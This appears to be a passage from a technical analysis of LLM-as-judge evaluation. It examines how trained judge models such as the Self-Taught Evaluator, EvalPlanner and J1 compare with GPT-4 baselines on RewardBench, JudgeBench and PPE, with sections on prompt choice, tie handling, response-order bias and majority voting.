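The resemblance isn't complete. In Neighbor, a weaker model answers the real instruction and a stronger source answers a similar instruction, so the bad answer tends to be more polished, whereas Mixtral wrote both answers in the Self-Taught Evaluator's training pairs. Zeng and colleagues also filtered their adversarial pairs (all the subsets except Natural) for difficulty. They collected eight verdicts on each candidate pair from ChatGPT-based judges and discarded the pair if most of the verdicts were right. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand,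 and expert annotators agreed on 94% of LLMBar's labels. Chat Hard's labels are therefore more reliable than those of most preference tests, but most of its pairs are harder and stranger than those a judge would see in ordinary use.

These pairs can largely determine the section score. Lambert and colleagues give the example of Starling-RM-34B, a scalar reward model that got 91% of the Natural pairs right but only 31% of the Neighbor pairs and 39% of the GPTInst pairs. It did much worse than guessing when a good-looking answer belonged to another question, and its Chat Hard score was 57.2. A judge that learns to spot this one fault could raise its Chat Hard score a lot without improving at anything else.

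The small judges look like examples of this. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of EvalPlanner on the same synthetic data as J1. It scored 84.0 on Chat Hard, above GPT-4o (76.1) and DeepSeek-R1 (83.6), a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It trailed both models on every other section, falling 4.7 to 10.6 points behind GPT-4o. If the small model had better general judgment than GPT-4o, it would be odd for that to show only on trick questions. A more plausible explanation is that its training data happen to suit that section.

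To compare sources of training data, Wang and colleagues trained the seed model for one round on each of four kinds of pairs.

| Training pairs | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| Human preferences about harmless replies | 97.2 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K), right and wrong solutions | 96.1 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 | 79.3 |
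| WildChat coding prompts | 96.6 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| WildChat reasoning prompts | 97.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 | 83.5 |

The coding pairs apparently also used altered instructions, yet they lowered the Chat Hard score by 3.0 points, while the reasoning pairs raised it by 11.7. So making the bad answers this way is not enough to raise the score. The subject of the prompts also has to fit the test, perhaps because LLMBar draws its instructions from general assistant datasets.

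Training can also raise the Chat Hard score without altered instructions. When Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2, whose labels come from human ratings, the score rose to 70.0 after one round and 77.2 after four, above GPT-4's 74.3. Training on the synthetic pairs had raised it to 80.3 after four rounds. When Saha and colleagues trained EvalPlanner on 2,500 MATH problems without altered instructions, Chat Hard rose from 70.2 to 79.8. Training on 2,500 WildChat prompts raised it to 82.9.

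In both comparisons, the altered instructions add about three points on Chat Hard. The resemblance therefore probably explains part of the 9.9-point lead over GPT-4, and maybe a larger share of the gains in small models. Most of the improvement, though, seems to come from training the model to judge at all. This is a hypothesis until someone publishes the judges' scores by subset. If the resemblance matters, the gains should be largest on Neighbor and GPTInst and smaller on GPTOut, whose bad answers respond to the right instruction but are wrong or useless.

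GPT-4's results on LLMBar suggest that the skill is fairly simple. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a prompt that just asked it to pick the better output, then with one that added written rules, such as "prioritize evaluating whether the output honestly executes the instruction". With the rules, its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 78.7% on Neighbor and from 76.6% to 86.4% on GPTInst, but only from 76.6% to 77.7% on GPTOut. Over all 419 pairs, it rose from about 76% to 84%. A few sentences in the prompt thus improved GPT-4's accuracy by almost as much as the Self-Taught Evaluator's lead on Chat Hard. The two results aren't directly comparable, because this was a 2023 version of GPT-4 and Chat Hard has some additional pairs. Still, part of what the judge learned in five rounds of training may be to check that a response answers the question asked, which a prompt can tell it to do directly.

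### Why Safety rose with every kind of training

In the ablation, Safety scores rose by 10 to 18 points whatever the training pairs were about, a very different pattern from Chat Hard. Pairs made from coding prompts raised Safety by 16.1 points, nearly as much as the 17.8 from human preferences about harmless replies, and grade-school math raised it by 10.2. None of the synthetic sources was chosen to teach a model about dangerous requests, so the most likely explanation is a general effect of learning to compare answers.

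It is less clear what that effect consists of. One guess is that the seed model may have sometimes declined to judge harmful text, or reacted to the harmful request instead of comparing the two replies to it. Any training that drills the model in comparing replies and then giving a verdict would fix this. Nobody has published a count of such failures for the seed model.

The effect isn't dependable either. Safety rose only to 72.8 when Llama 3 wrote the training judgments for Mixtral's answers, but reached 85.7 when Mixtral wrote them itself. Safety accounts for about four fifths of the difference in overall score between the two versions, so the advantage of using Mixtral's judgments was mostly limited to that section.

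Safety scores also vary with the testing setup. Wang and colleagues report a Safety score of 76.3 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Saha and colleagues report 82.8 for a model of the same name, in both cases without training it as a judge. Its other section scores differ by less than a point. The Self-Taught Evaluator's 4.3-point lead over GPT-4 on Safety is smaller than this 6.5-point discrepancy, so it is weak evidence, but its 22.3-point gain over its seed is too large to dismiss for the same reason.

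A judge that always preferred the refusal would score 66.2% on Safety, compared with 50% for random guessing, because a refusal is the right choice in 490 of the 740 pairs. In the other 250, the right choice is a helpful reply to a harmless request that contains alarming words. The seed model scored 69.2%, only 3 points higher than a judge that always prefers refusals, although it may have made different kinds of mistakes.

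Because of this mixture, models with similar Safety scores can have opposite tendencies. Lambert and colleagues report Safety scores of 83.9 for tulu-2-dpo-70b and 82.6 for stablelm-2-12b-chat, both open models. On the harmless requests, tulu-2-dpo-70b picks the helpful reply 90.4% of the time, compared with only 56.8% for stablelm-2-12b-chat, which makes up for it by choosing refusals more reliably when refusing is right. A developer who used stablelm-2-12b-chat to train a chatbot would probably get one that refuses too much, and could not have predicted this from the Safety score. Readers who care about the Safety lead therefore need separate results for the harmless requests.

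### Why Reasoning stalled

The Self-Taught Evaluator's Reasoning score was 78.5 for the seed model and 82.6, 81.7, 83.9, 82.2 and 81.0 after each of the five rounds. The overall score kept rising between the first round and the fifth, from 83.9 to 88.3, because Chat Hard gained another 15.2 points and Safety another 5.8. Chat and Reasoning both fell slightly over the same rounds.

The decline in Reasoning is small: 1.6 points, or about 14 mathematics pairs or 31 code pairs, which could be chance. But it is notable that Reasoning did not improve at all after the first round, because the method is promoted for repeated self-improvement, and especially since Wang and colleagues deliberately chose reasoning prompts.

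The seed model was capable of a higher Reasoning score. After one round of training on the human-labeled HelpSteer2 dataset, it scored 86.7, close to GPT-4's 86.9. So although four rounds on synthetic pairs and four on human labels produced nearly equal overall scores, the judge trained on synthetic pairs was better on Chat and Chat Hard but worse on Reasoning.

One plausible reason is that the bad answer in an altered-instruction pair is usually a decent answer to a different question, so the judge can reject it by noticing the mismatch, without having to find an error in the working. In RewardBench's Reasoning section, both answers address the same problem and one contains a bug or a wrong step, so the judge has to find the error. HelpSteer2 pairs are more like the Reasoning pairs, since both answers respond to the same prompt and the annotators rated correctness. GSM8K pairs are closer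 still, and in the ablation they gave the highest Reasoning score of the four sources, 83.0.

The quality of the pairs can't be the whole explanation, because better judgments also raised the Reasoning score. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on HelpSteer2, then had it write the judgments for a new round of synthetic training. The judge trained this way scored 85.8 on Reasoning, compared with 82.6 for the judge from the normal first round.

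The Self-Taught Evaluator behind the headline claim is worse than GPT-4 at reasoning, but another version is not. Saha and colleagues list a Self-Taught Evaluator with an overall score of 90.0 and a Reasoning score of 88.4. This must be a different version from the one in the August 2024 results, because all its section scores except Chat differ from even the majority-vote result. It beats the January 2024 GPT-4 in every section, including Reasoning by 1.5 points. A better seed model might explain the improvement. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scores 85 to 86 on Reasoning without any judge training, about seven points more than the Llama 3 model used in 2024.

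### What the MATH pairs added to EvalPlanner and J1

J1-Llama-70B ties GPT-4o on Chat and beats it in the other three sections. Part of this was already true of its seed model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so it helps to separate the lead the seed model already had from what training added.

| Section | GPT-4o | J1's seed model | J1-Llama-70B | Seed's lead over GPT-4o | Change from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
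| Chat | 96.1 | 96.9 | 96.1 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Chat Hard | 76.1 | 77.4 | 90.1 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| Safety | 88.1 | 77.6 | 91.9 | −10.5 | +14.3 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 89.6 | 94.9 | +3.0 | +5.3 |

Chat Hard and Safety again account for most of the training gain, about 86%. J1 differs most clearly from the Self-Taught Evaluator in Reasoning, where J1's seed model already beat GPT-4o and training added 5.3 points.

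The MATH pairs may explain that improvement, but Whitehouse and colleagues don't report results for a version of J1 trained without them. The closest evidence comes from Saha and colleagues, who trained EvalPlanner on MATH alone and on WildChat alone and reported section scores for each.

| EvalPlanner's training pairs | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
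| 2,500 from WildChat | 98.3 | 82.9 | 91.7 | 89.3 |
| 2,500 from MATH | 98.6 | 79.8 | 90.1 | 93.4 |
| All 22,000, in two rounds | 97.5 | 89.4 | 93.0 | 95.5 |

The MATH pairs raised the Reasoning score by 7.4 points and the WildChat pairs raised it by 3.3, so a J1 trained without MATH pairs would probably still beat GPT-4o on Reasoning, but by less. The WildChat-only version of EvalPlanner led GPT-4o by 2.7 points on Reasoning, and the full version led by 8.9.

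Training on MATH problems also raised scores outside mathematics, by 9.6 points on Chat Hard and 7.3 on Safety, which fits the idea that much of the benefit is general. When Saha and colleagues went from three plans with four executions each to five plans with eight each, still using only MATH problems, every section improved by between 1.2 and 2.6 points, and Chat Hard improved the most.

The mathematics training data also resembles the test. RewardBench takes its mathematics pairs from PRM800K, which consists of model-written solutions to problems from MATH, the same collection that EvalPlanner and J1 trained on. Both the test pairs and the training pairs consist of a correct solution and a faulty one. Competition mathematics, which makes up half of the Reasoning score, is therefore the kind of reasoning the judges practiced most directly, though they did not necessarily train on the test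 problems.

J1's Reasoning score of 94.9 is the average of its mathematics and code scores, which aren't published separately. Since the code score can't exceed 100, J1 must have judged at least 89.8% of the mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 76.3% for the January 2024 GPT-4. J1 is therefore much better than that model at checking competition mathematics on this test. It can't be much better on code, because GPT-4 was already close to perfect on the code pairs.

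J1's lead over reasoning models is again concentrated in Chat Hard and Safety. It beats OpenAI's o1-mini by 6.2 points on average, but by only 0.7 on Reasoning. It beats DeepSeek-R1 by 2.6 points on average but trails it by 2.5 on Reasoning. Weighting each section by its number of pairs reduces the overall lead over DeepSeek-R1 to 1.3 points.

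## Checking the GPT-4 baseline

When both scores are calculated the same way, the Self-Taught Evaluator beats GPT-4 by 2.4 points on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4's score from the leaderboard. This is normal practice, and the people who ran GPT-4 had no reason to make it look bad. But the score depends on their choice of model version, prompt and scoring rule, and some of these choices change a judge's score by much more than 2.4 points.

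A reader should find out which version of GPT-4 was tested, what prompt it was given, who ran the test, how the testers counted ties and unreadable verdicts, and who wrote the answers being judged. The new judge's seed model's score before any training is also helpful.

### Versions and copied scores

Research on AI judges has used at least seven versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, dated from March 2023 to August 2024. Wang and colleagues compared their Self-Taught Evaluator with the version from 25 January 2024. By the time their paper came out in August, OpenAI had released a newer GPT-4 Turbo and the first GPT-4o. Later papers report a RewardBench score of 86.7 for GPT-4o, compared with 85.9 for the January version, which reduces the Self-Taught Evaluator's lead from 2.4 points to 1.6.

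*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which introduced a judge called DeepSeek-GRM, lists the 86.7 score among results reported elsewhere and identifies the model only as "GPT-4o", with no date. OpenAI released more than one version under that name, so this information alone isn't enough to repeat the measurement.

The Self-Taught Evaluator and GPT-4 were probably given the same prompts, because Wang and colleagues tested their judge with the leaderboard's standard procedure. But the conditions weren't quite equal, because their judge had been trained on thousands of examples that used the standard prompt and GPT-4 had not.

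Different teams also get different scores for the same model on the same test:

| Model | Test | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | RewardBench | 82.2 (Wang and colleagues), 84.0 (Saha and colleagues) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | JudgeBench | 73.1 (the benchmark's own paper), 68.9 (Whitehouse and colleagues) |
| o1-mini | JudgeBench | 65.7 (the benchmark's own paper), 64.2 (Whitehouse and colleagues) |
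| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | JudgeBench | 40.9 (the benchmark's own paper), 32.3 (Whitehouse and colleagues) |

The 1.8-point gap for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is larger than the Self-Taught Evaluator's 1.6-point lead over GPT-4o, so that lead could disappear if one team ran both models. EvalPlanner and J1 lead GPT-4o on RewardBench by 6.5 to 7 points, so a discrepancy of this size would not eliminate their leads.

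### How much the prompt matters

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o with two different prompts on *JudgeBench*, a set of 350 pairs of answers to hard questions. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other is not. The plain prompt allows only a verdict and includes the instruction "Do NOT provide any explanation for your choice." The other prompt comes from Arena-Hard, a leaderboard that uses an LLM judge. It tells the judge to answer the question first, compare both responses with its own answer and correct any mistakes it finds. The judge then picks one of five verdicts, including a tie.

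| Category | Pairs | Plain prompt | Own answer first | Change in correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 44.2% | 50.6% | +10 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 48.0% | 54.1% | +6 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 66.1% | 75.0% | +5 |
| Coding | 42 | 61.9% | 59.5% | −1 |
| All | 350 | 50.9% | 56.6% | +20 |

A paper that quoted the first score would give its own judge an extra 5.7 points over GPT-4o. (Even the 50.9% is well above chance, because Tan and colleagues tested both orders of each pair.)

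The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of writing an answer first, because the second prompt also allows reasoning and ties. Still, the pattern by category makes some sense. The loss in coding is a single pair, which is best read as no difference between the prompts. Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o solve the problems directly. It solved 73.8% of the coding problems but judged only 59.5% of the coding pairs correctly, even after writing its own solution. In mathematics, it solved 58.9% of the problems and judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly. Perhaps a program that differs from the judge's own is harder to check than a final number that differs.

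Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) similarly compared the Arena-Hard prompt with one from AlpacaEval, an older leaderboard, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One half of PPE tests whether a judge agrees with people's votes between two chatbot answers. The other half, called Correctness, tests whether the judge prefers right answers to wrong ones on questions with checkable solutions.

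| Judge | Human votes, AlpacaEval prompt | Human votes, Arena-Hard prompt | Correctness, AlpacaEval prompt | Correctness, Arena-Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 67.1 | 67.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.3 | 67.3 | 59 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.8 | 66.5 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 65.3 | 64.3 | 59 | 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.1 | 65.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
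| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.0 | 63.0 | Not reported | Not reported |

On Correctness, all three models scored 4 to 9 points higher with the Arena-Hard prompt. Claude's accuracy rose from 63% to 86% on mathematics but only from 52% to 54% on code, much like GPT-4o's results on JudgeBench. On human votes, the Arena-Hard prompt helped the OpenAI models and Claude but made Llama and both Gemini models slightly worse, so no single prompt is fair to every judge. The effect also varied by question, with GPT-4o gaining 4.4 points on mathematics questions and losing 1.4 on easy ones.

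In the J1 paper, Whitehouse and colleagues give GPT-4o's PPE scores as 67.1 on human votes and 57.6 on Correctness, for an average of 62.3, and mark them as copied from earlier papers. The 67.1 is the score that Frick and colleagues got with the AlpacaEval prompt. Their table has no Correctness score for GPT-4o, but the same 57.6 appears in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, next to scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.8) and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (59.2) that match the ones Frick and colleagues got with the AlpacaEval prompt. GPT-4o's 57.6 almost certainly comes from that prompt too. So J1, which writes around 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, was compared with GPT-4o running on the weaker of two available prompts.

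If the better prompt helped GPT-4o as much as it helped the other three models, GPT-4o would score about 62 to 67 on Correctness and 65 to 67 overall. J1-Llama-70B, at 69.6, would still lead, but by roughly 2.5 to 5 points instead of 7.3.

### Ties and unreadable verdicts

Some prompts let the judge call a tie, although one answer in every JudgeBench pair is wrong. Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and count one correct verdict plus one tie as correct. Two ties or two contradictory verdicts count as wrong. Whitehouse and colleagues require the correct verdict in both orders.

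Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. It is right both times on 40 pairs, right once and tied once on 20, and wrong on the rest. It scores 60% under the first rule, which counts those 20 pairs as correct, and 40% under the second, which doesn't. This difference may partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has two JudgeBench scores almost nine points apart, though the prompts may also have differed.

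*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* uses another method for judges that give each answer a score. It breaks ties between two answers by shuffling them randomly, so a tie is worth half a point on average.

In extreme cases, a score can reflect the format more than the judging. Tan and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and collected 700 verdicts with each prompt. It picked the first answer 624 times with the plain prompt and called a tie 618 times with the Arena-Hard prompt. Its scores were 7.4% and 6.6% respectively, far below what guessing would achieve, and they are little evidence of whether it can recognize a correct answer.

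Judges also sometimes fail to give a usable verdict. One version of Prometheus 2, a judge trained on GPT-4's feedback, produced 246 unreadable verdicts out of 700, including "10/10" and "Neither A nor B". (The paper's text gives 215, but the counts in its table add up only with 246.) When a judge using the Arena-Hard prompt ran out of space before reaching a verdict, Tan and colleagues let it continue for up to 4,096 more tokens. A team that skipped this step would record a lower score for the same model. Tan and colleagues published counts of ties and unreadable verdicts for the trained judges but not for GPT-4o, so readers can't tell how many of GPT-4o's losses came from them.

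### Who wrote the answers

GPT-4o wrote both answers in every standard JudgeBench pair. Tan and colleagues started with difficult questions that have known solutions, from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and checked them automatically. They dropped questions where the answers were all right or all wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each remaining question.

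They also removed answers that had failed only on formatting. In one case, GPT-4o identified the right jaw muscle but wrote its letter as "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII". Because one model wrote both answers, they are similar in style and length. Correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561, so preferring the longer answer doesn't help a judge.

The drawback is that this procedure selects exactly the questions on which GPT-4o is inconsistent. If it knows an answer well enough to get it right every time, the question never enters the test. Other models have different weak spots, so the selection is less harsh on them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this bias and measured it by making a second set of 270 pairs with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

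| Judge | Pairs written by GPT-4o | Pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude leads by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs and trails by 9.1 on its own, so which model is the better judge depends on which one wrote the pairs.

A rough calculation can separate the handicap from the difficulty of the pairs. Assume that judging its own answers costs each model the same number of points, h, and that one set is harder than the other by a fixed amount for everyone. The difficulty then cancels out within each column, and the two gaps add up to twice the handicap:

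2h = (64.3 − 56.6) + (53.9 − 44.8) = 16.8, so h = 8.4

On these assumptions, GPT-4o would score about 65% on pairs as hard as its own but written by another model, about the same as Claude's 64.3%. Claude's pairs would be about 11 points harder. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and the two sets have different mixes of subjects, so GPT-4o's handicap could easily be several points larger or smaller. But the handicap is probably larger than the effect of the prompt, and any judge that beats GPT-4o on the standard pairs benefits from it.

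PPE may have the opposite problem. Frick and colleagues took its human votes from conversations with 20 chatbots, five of which were versions of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Judges tend to favor their own model's answers, and a quarter of these answers came from GPT-4o or its close relatives. It's unclear whether this raised or lowered GPT-4o's score, since people may have liked those answers too. On Correctness, the answers came from four smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini but not GPT-4o.

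### The untrained seed as a control

Splitting each judge's lead over GPT-4 into its seed model's lead and the gain from training, as with J1's section scores, gives these overall results:

| Judge and test | GPT-4 or GPT-4o | Seed | Trained judge | Seed's lead | Added by training | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator, RewardBench | 85.9 | 76.1 | 88.3 | −9.9 | +12.3 | +2.4 |
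| EvalPlanner, RewardBench | 86.7 | 84.0 | 93.9 | −2.7 | +9.8 | +7.1 |
| J1-Llama-70B, RewardBench | 86.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 | −1.4 | +7.9 | +6.5 |
| J1-Llama-70B, PPE | 62.3 | 65.8 | 69.6 | +3.5 | +3.8 | +7.3 |

(The differences come from unrounded averages where the section scores allow it.)

On RewardBench, all three seed models scored below the GPT-4 baseline before training, so the whole lead came from training. On PPE, J1's seed, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was already 3.5 points ahead of GPT-4o, which is nearly half of J1's final lead. With a better prompt, GPT-4o would probably have scored about the same as the seed.

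Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an even older model, averages 62.2 on PPE with the AlpacaEval prompt, practically equal to GPT-4o's 62.3. So on this benchmark, the claim "matches GPT-4o without human preference labels for judging" is true of an ordinary chat model that nobody trained as a judge.

New releases of Llama also improved at judging without special training. The 70-billion-parameter Instruct model's plain average on RewardBench was 76.1 in its first version, 82 to 84 in version 3.1, and 85.4 in version 3.3. The total gain of 9.3 points is about three quarters of what the Self-Taught Evaluator gained from five rounds of training. Size seems to have mattered less, since Wang and colleagues measured 83.7 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, only 1.5 points above their score for the 70-billion version.

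Judge training is still useful, since EvalPlanner and J1 added 8 to 10 points to these stronger seeds. But a developer who can wait a few months for a better general model may get much of the same benefit without training a judge. A paper that reports only the gap to GPT-4 doesn't show this.

### What a GPT-4 match is worth now

GPT-4o is a weak judge by the standards of 2025. Tan and colleagues ran newer reasoning models on the same JudgeBench pairs with the same Arena-Hard prompt:

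| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from January 2025, got every coding pair right at its highest effort setting. Even with eight points added to offset its handicap, GPT-4o would be about 16 points behind o3-mini. J1-Llama-70B, at 60.0, is much closer to GPT-4o than to o3-mini. The effort setting alone changes o3-mini's score by ten points, so a version name isn't enough to identify the baseline for reasoning models.

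The best evidence for 2026 comes from *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on RewardBench and its harder 2025 successor, RewardBench 2, where the judge usually picks the best of four answers. Each judge ran first with an ordinary prompt, then with a prompt that added a written guide to judging the kind of question being asked. The model's weights stayed the same.

| Judge | RewardBench 2, ordinary prompt | RewardBench 2, with guide | RewardBench, ordinary prompt | RewardBench, with guide |
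|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 70.5 | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 62.0 | 75.4 | 85.5 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3 | 86.8 | 89.7 | 93.8 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model from 2026, scores three points higher than GPT-4o (86.7) on RewardBench with an ordinary prompt. With a guide, it does about as well as EvalPlanner (93.9) and J1 (93.3). The far smaller Qwen3-8B scores slightly higher than GPT-4o when it has a guide. These comparisons are approximate because Yue and colleagues set aside some of the test cases to write the guides.

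The main caveat is that a model wrote each guide after seeing 100 set-aside labeled cases from the same part of the benchmark, so the guides contain information about what that benchmark rewards. With a guide, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 68.0 to 96.4 on safety in RewardBench 2, which looks more like learning the benchmark's policy on refusals than an improvement in judgment. Guides also transfer poorly between some tasks. One written for RewardBench's Chat Hard section lowered accuracy on the Chat section by 13.3 points.

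Longer instructions don't always help. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own list of criteria for each question before judging, its RewardBench 2 score fell from 57.0 to 50.6. A baseline needs a prompt that has been tested on different cases from those in the final comparison.

### A specification for a fair baseline

One team should run every model on the same pairs with the same scoring code:

1. Include a dated version of GPT-4o, a current general model, the untrained seed and the trained judge. Publish the temperature, effort setting and token limit for each.
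2. Try at least two prompts per model, one that asks only for a verdict and one that asks for the judge's own answer first. Choose between them on separate pairs, and give every model the same number of attempts.
3. Show each pair in both orders, apply one rule for ties, and publish the number of ties and unreadable verdicts for every model.
4. Use answers from models that aren't judges in the comparison, or report the scores separately for each model that wrote them.
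5. Give every judge the same number of samples per pair, so that a majority vote never competes with a single GPT-4o verdict.

Testing four models on RewardBench with two prompts and two response orders would take about 48,000 judgments. Wang and colleagues sampled more than 300,000 judgments in a single round of training, so cost is not a good reason to copy the baseline instead of rerunning it.

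## Accounting for response order, majority voting and chance

The Self-Taught Evaluator's RewardBench score depends on the order of the two answers it compares. The judge scored 85.5 when Wang and colleagues put the better answer first in every pair, and 91.1 when they put it second. That 5.6-point gap is more than twice the judge's recalculated lead over GPT-4, which is 2.4 points. RewardBench normally shuffles the answers, so the published score of 88.3 falls between the two.

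The shuffle adds some noise, as five random orders gave scores from 88.3 to 88.9. Wang and colleagues ran RewardBench with greedy decoding, so the judge always generates the most likely next token and gives one fixed judgment of each prompt. Response order was therefore probably the only thing that varied, and it can change the score by about half a point. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the average score from the two fixed orders, which is also 88.3.

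### What a score in one order hides

The Self-Taught Evaluator leans slightly toward the second answer. Over the two fixed-order runs it picked the first answer about 47% of the time, 2.8 points short of half. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the same kind of lean for 21 general models on MT-Bench. Some of their results:

| Judge | Distance from picking the first answer half the time |
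|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (J1's seed model) | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

The Self-Taught Evaluator seems to have less position bias than GPT-4o, although the two figures come from different tests. Newer models aren't reliably better, since GPT-5.4 has almost twice as much position bias as GPT-4o. A judge can also be biased even if its verdicts are repeatable. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time Norman and colleagues reran them with the answers in the same order, but a judge that always picked the first answer would also repeat its verdicts.

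A judge can also have almost no overall lean and still change its verdict often. On PPE Correctness, J1-Llama-70B scored 72.9 in one order and 72.3 in the other, which looks stable. But Whitehouse and colleagues report that it was right in both orders on only 61.2% of the pairs. The other shares follow by subtraction:

| J1-Llama-70B's verdicts on PPE Correctness | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 61.2% |
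| Right only in the first order | 11.7% |
| Right only in the second order | 11.1% |
| Wrong in both orders | 16.0% |

On almost 23% of the pairs, whether J1 is right depends on the order of the answers. Whitehouse and colleagues report that 21.9% of verdicts changed with the order, and unreadable verdicts might explain the small difference. In either order, J1 gets credit for about half of these pairs, as random guessing would, so its scores in the two orders are close.

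For any judge that always picks a winner, accuracy averaged over the two response orders equals the share of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half the share it gets right in only one.

A judge can change its verdict when the answers are swapped even if it has no preference for a position. Swapping the answers changes the prompt, and any small change may flip a close verdict. Sampling adds more changes. On the HelpSteer2 validation pairs, where Wang and colleagues sampled the judgments instead of using greedy decoding, the Self-Taught Evaluator scored 71.6 and 70.3 in the two orders but only 60.6 when a verdict had to be correct in both. Some of the verdicts that differed between orders would have changed even without a swap. To separate the effect of sampling from that of the swap, a tester can run the same order twice and count how many verdicts change.

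Testing a small judge with the responses in only one order can be badly misleading. On JudgeBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 67.4 in one order and 42.3 in the other, while the 8B version of EvalPlanner scored 38.2 and 62.8. Using only the first order would put the untrained Llama 29 points ahead of the trained judge and almost level with J1-Llama-70B at 68.9. Using only the second would put EvalPlanner 20 points ahead. When judges must be right in both orders, the scores are 32.3 and 30.3, so both small models do poorly on this test.

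Measuring accuracy in only one response order can also miss improvements. J1's consistency reward raised the 8B model's both-order accuracy on PPE Correctness from 39.1 to 43.9, while its accuracy in the first order fell slightly, from 59.2 to 58.4.

The relevant accuracy figure depends on how a developer will use the judge. If the pipeline shows the judge each pair once, in a random order, average one-order accuracy predicts how often the verdict will be correct. If it shows each pair in both orders and discards contradictory verdicts, both-order accuracy is the share of pairs that yield a correct verdict. Used this second way, J1 would be right on 61% of the pairs, wrong on 16% and undecided on the rest.

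### When a majority vote helps and when it hurts

Suppose a judge has a probability p of being right each time it judges a particular pair. With an odd number of votes n, the probability that the majority is right is:

V(n, p) = sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of n. For three votes, the formula simplifies to 3p² − 2p³. If p is 0.6, the majority of three votes is right 64.8% of the time, and the majority of 31 votes is right 87% of the time. If p is 0.4, the majority of 31 votes is right only 13% of the time. As the number of votes grows, accuracy on a pair approaches 100% when p is above one half and 0% when p is below it, and it stays at 50% when p is exactly one half.

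The Meta papers use 32 votes, which can split 16 to 16. If a coin flip settles ties, 32 votes are exactly as accurate as 31.

The effect on a benchmark depends on the mixture of pairs. Take an invented test with 100 pairs:

| Group | Pairs | p | Expected right, 1 vote | 3 votes | 31 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 0.95 | 76.0 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| Close | 10 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
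| Misjudged | 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 100 | | 85.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 |

Voting raises the total by 3.8, and three votes are enough for most of the gain. The gain comes mainly from easy pairs, where voting removes occasional errors. Voting lowers accuracy on pairs the judge usually gets wrong, because it removes the occasional correct verdicts.

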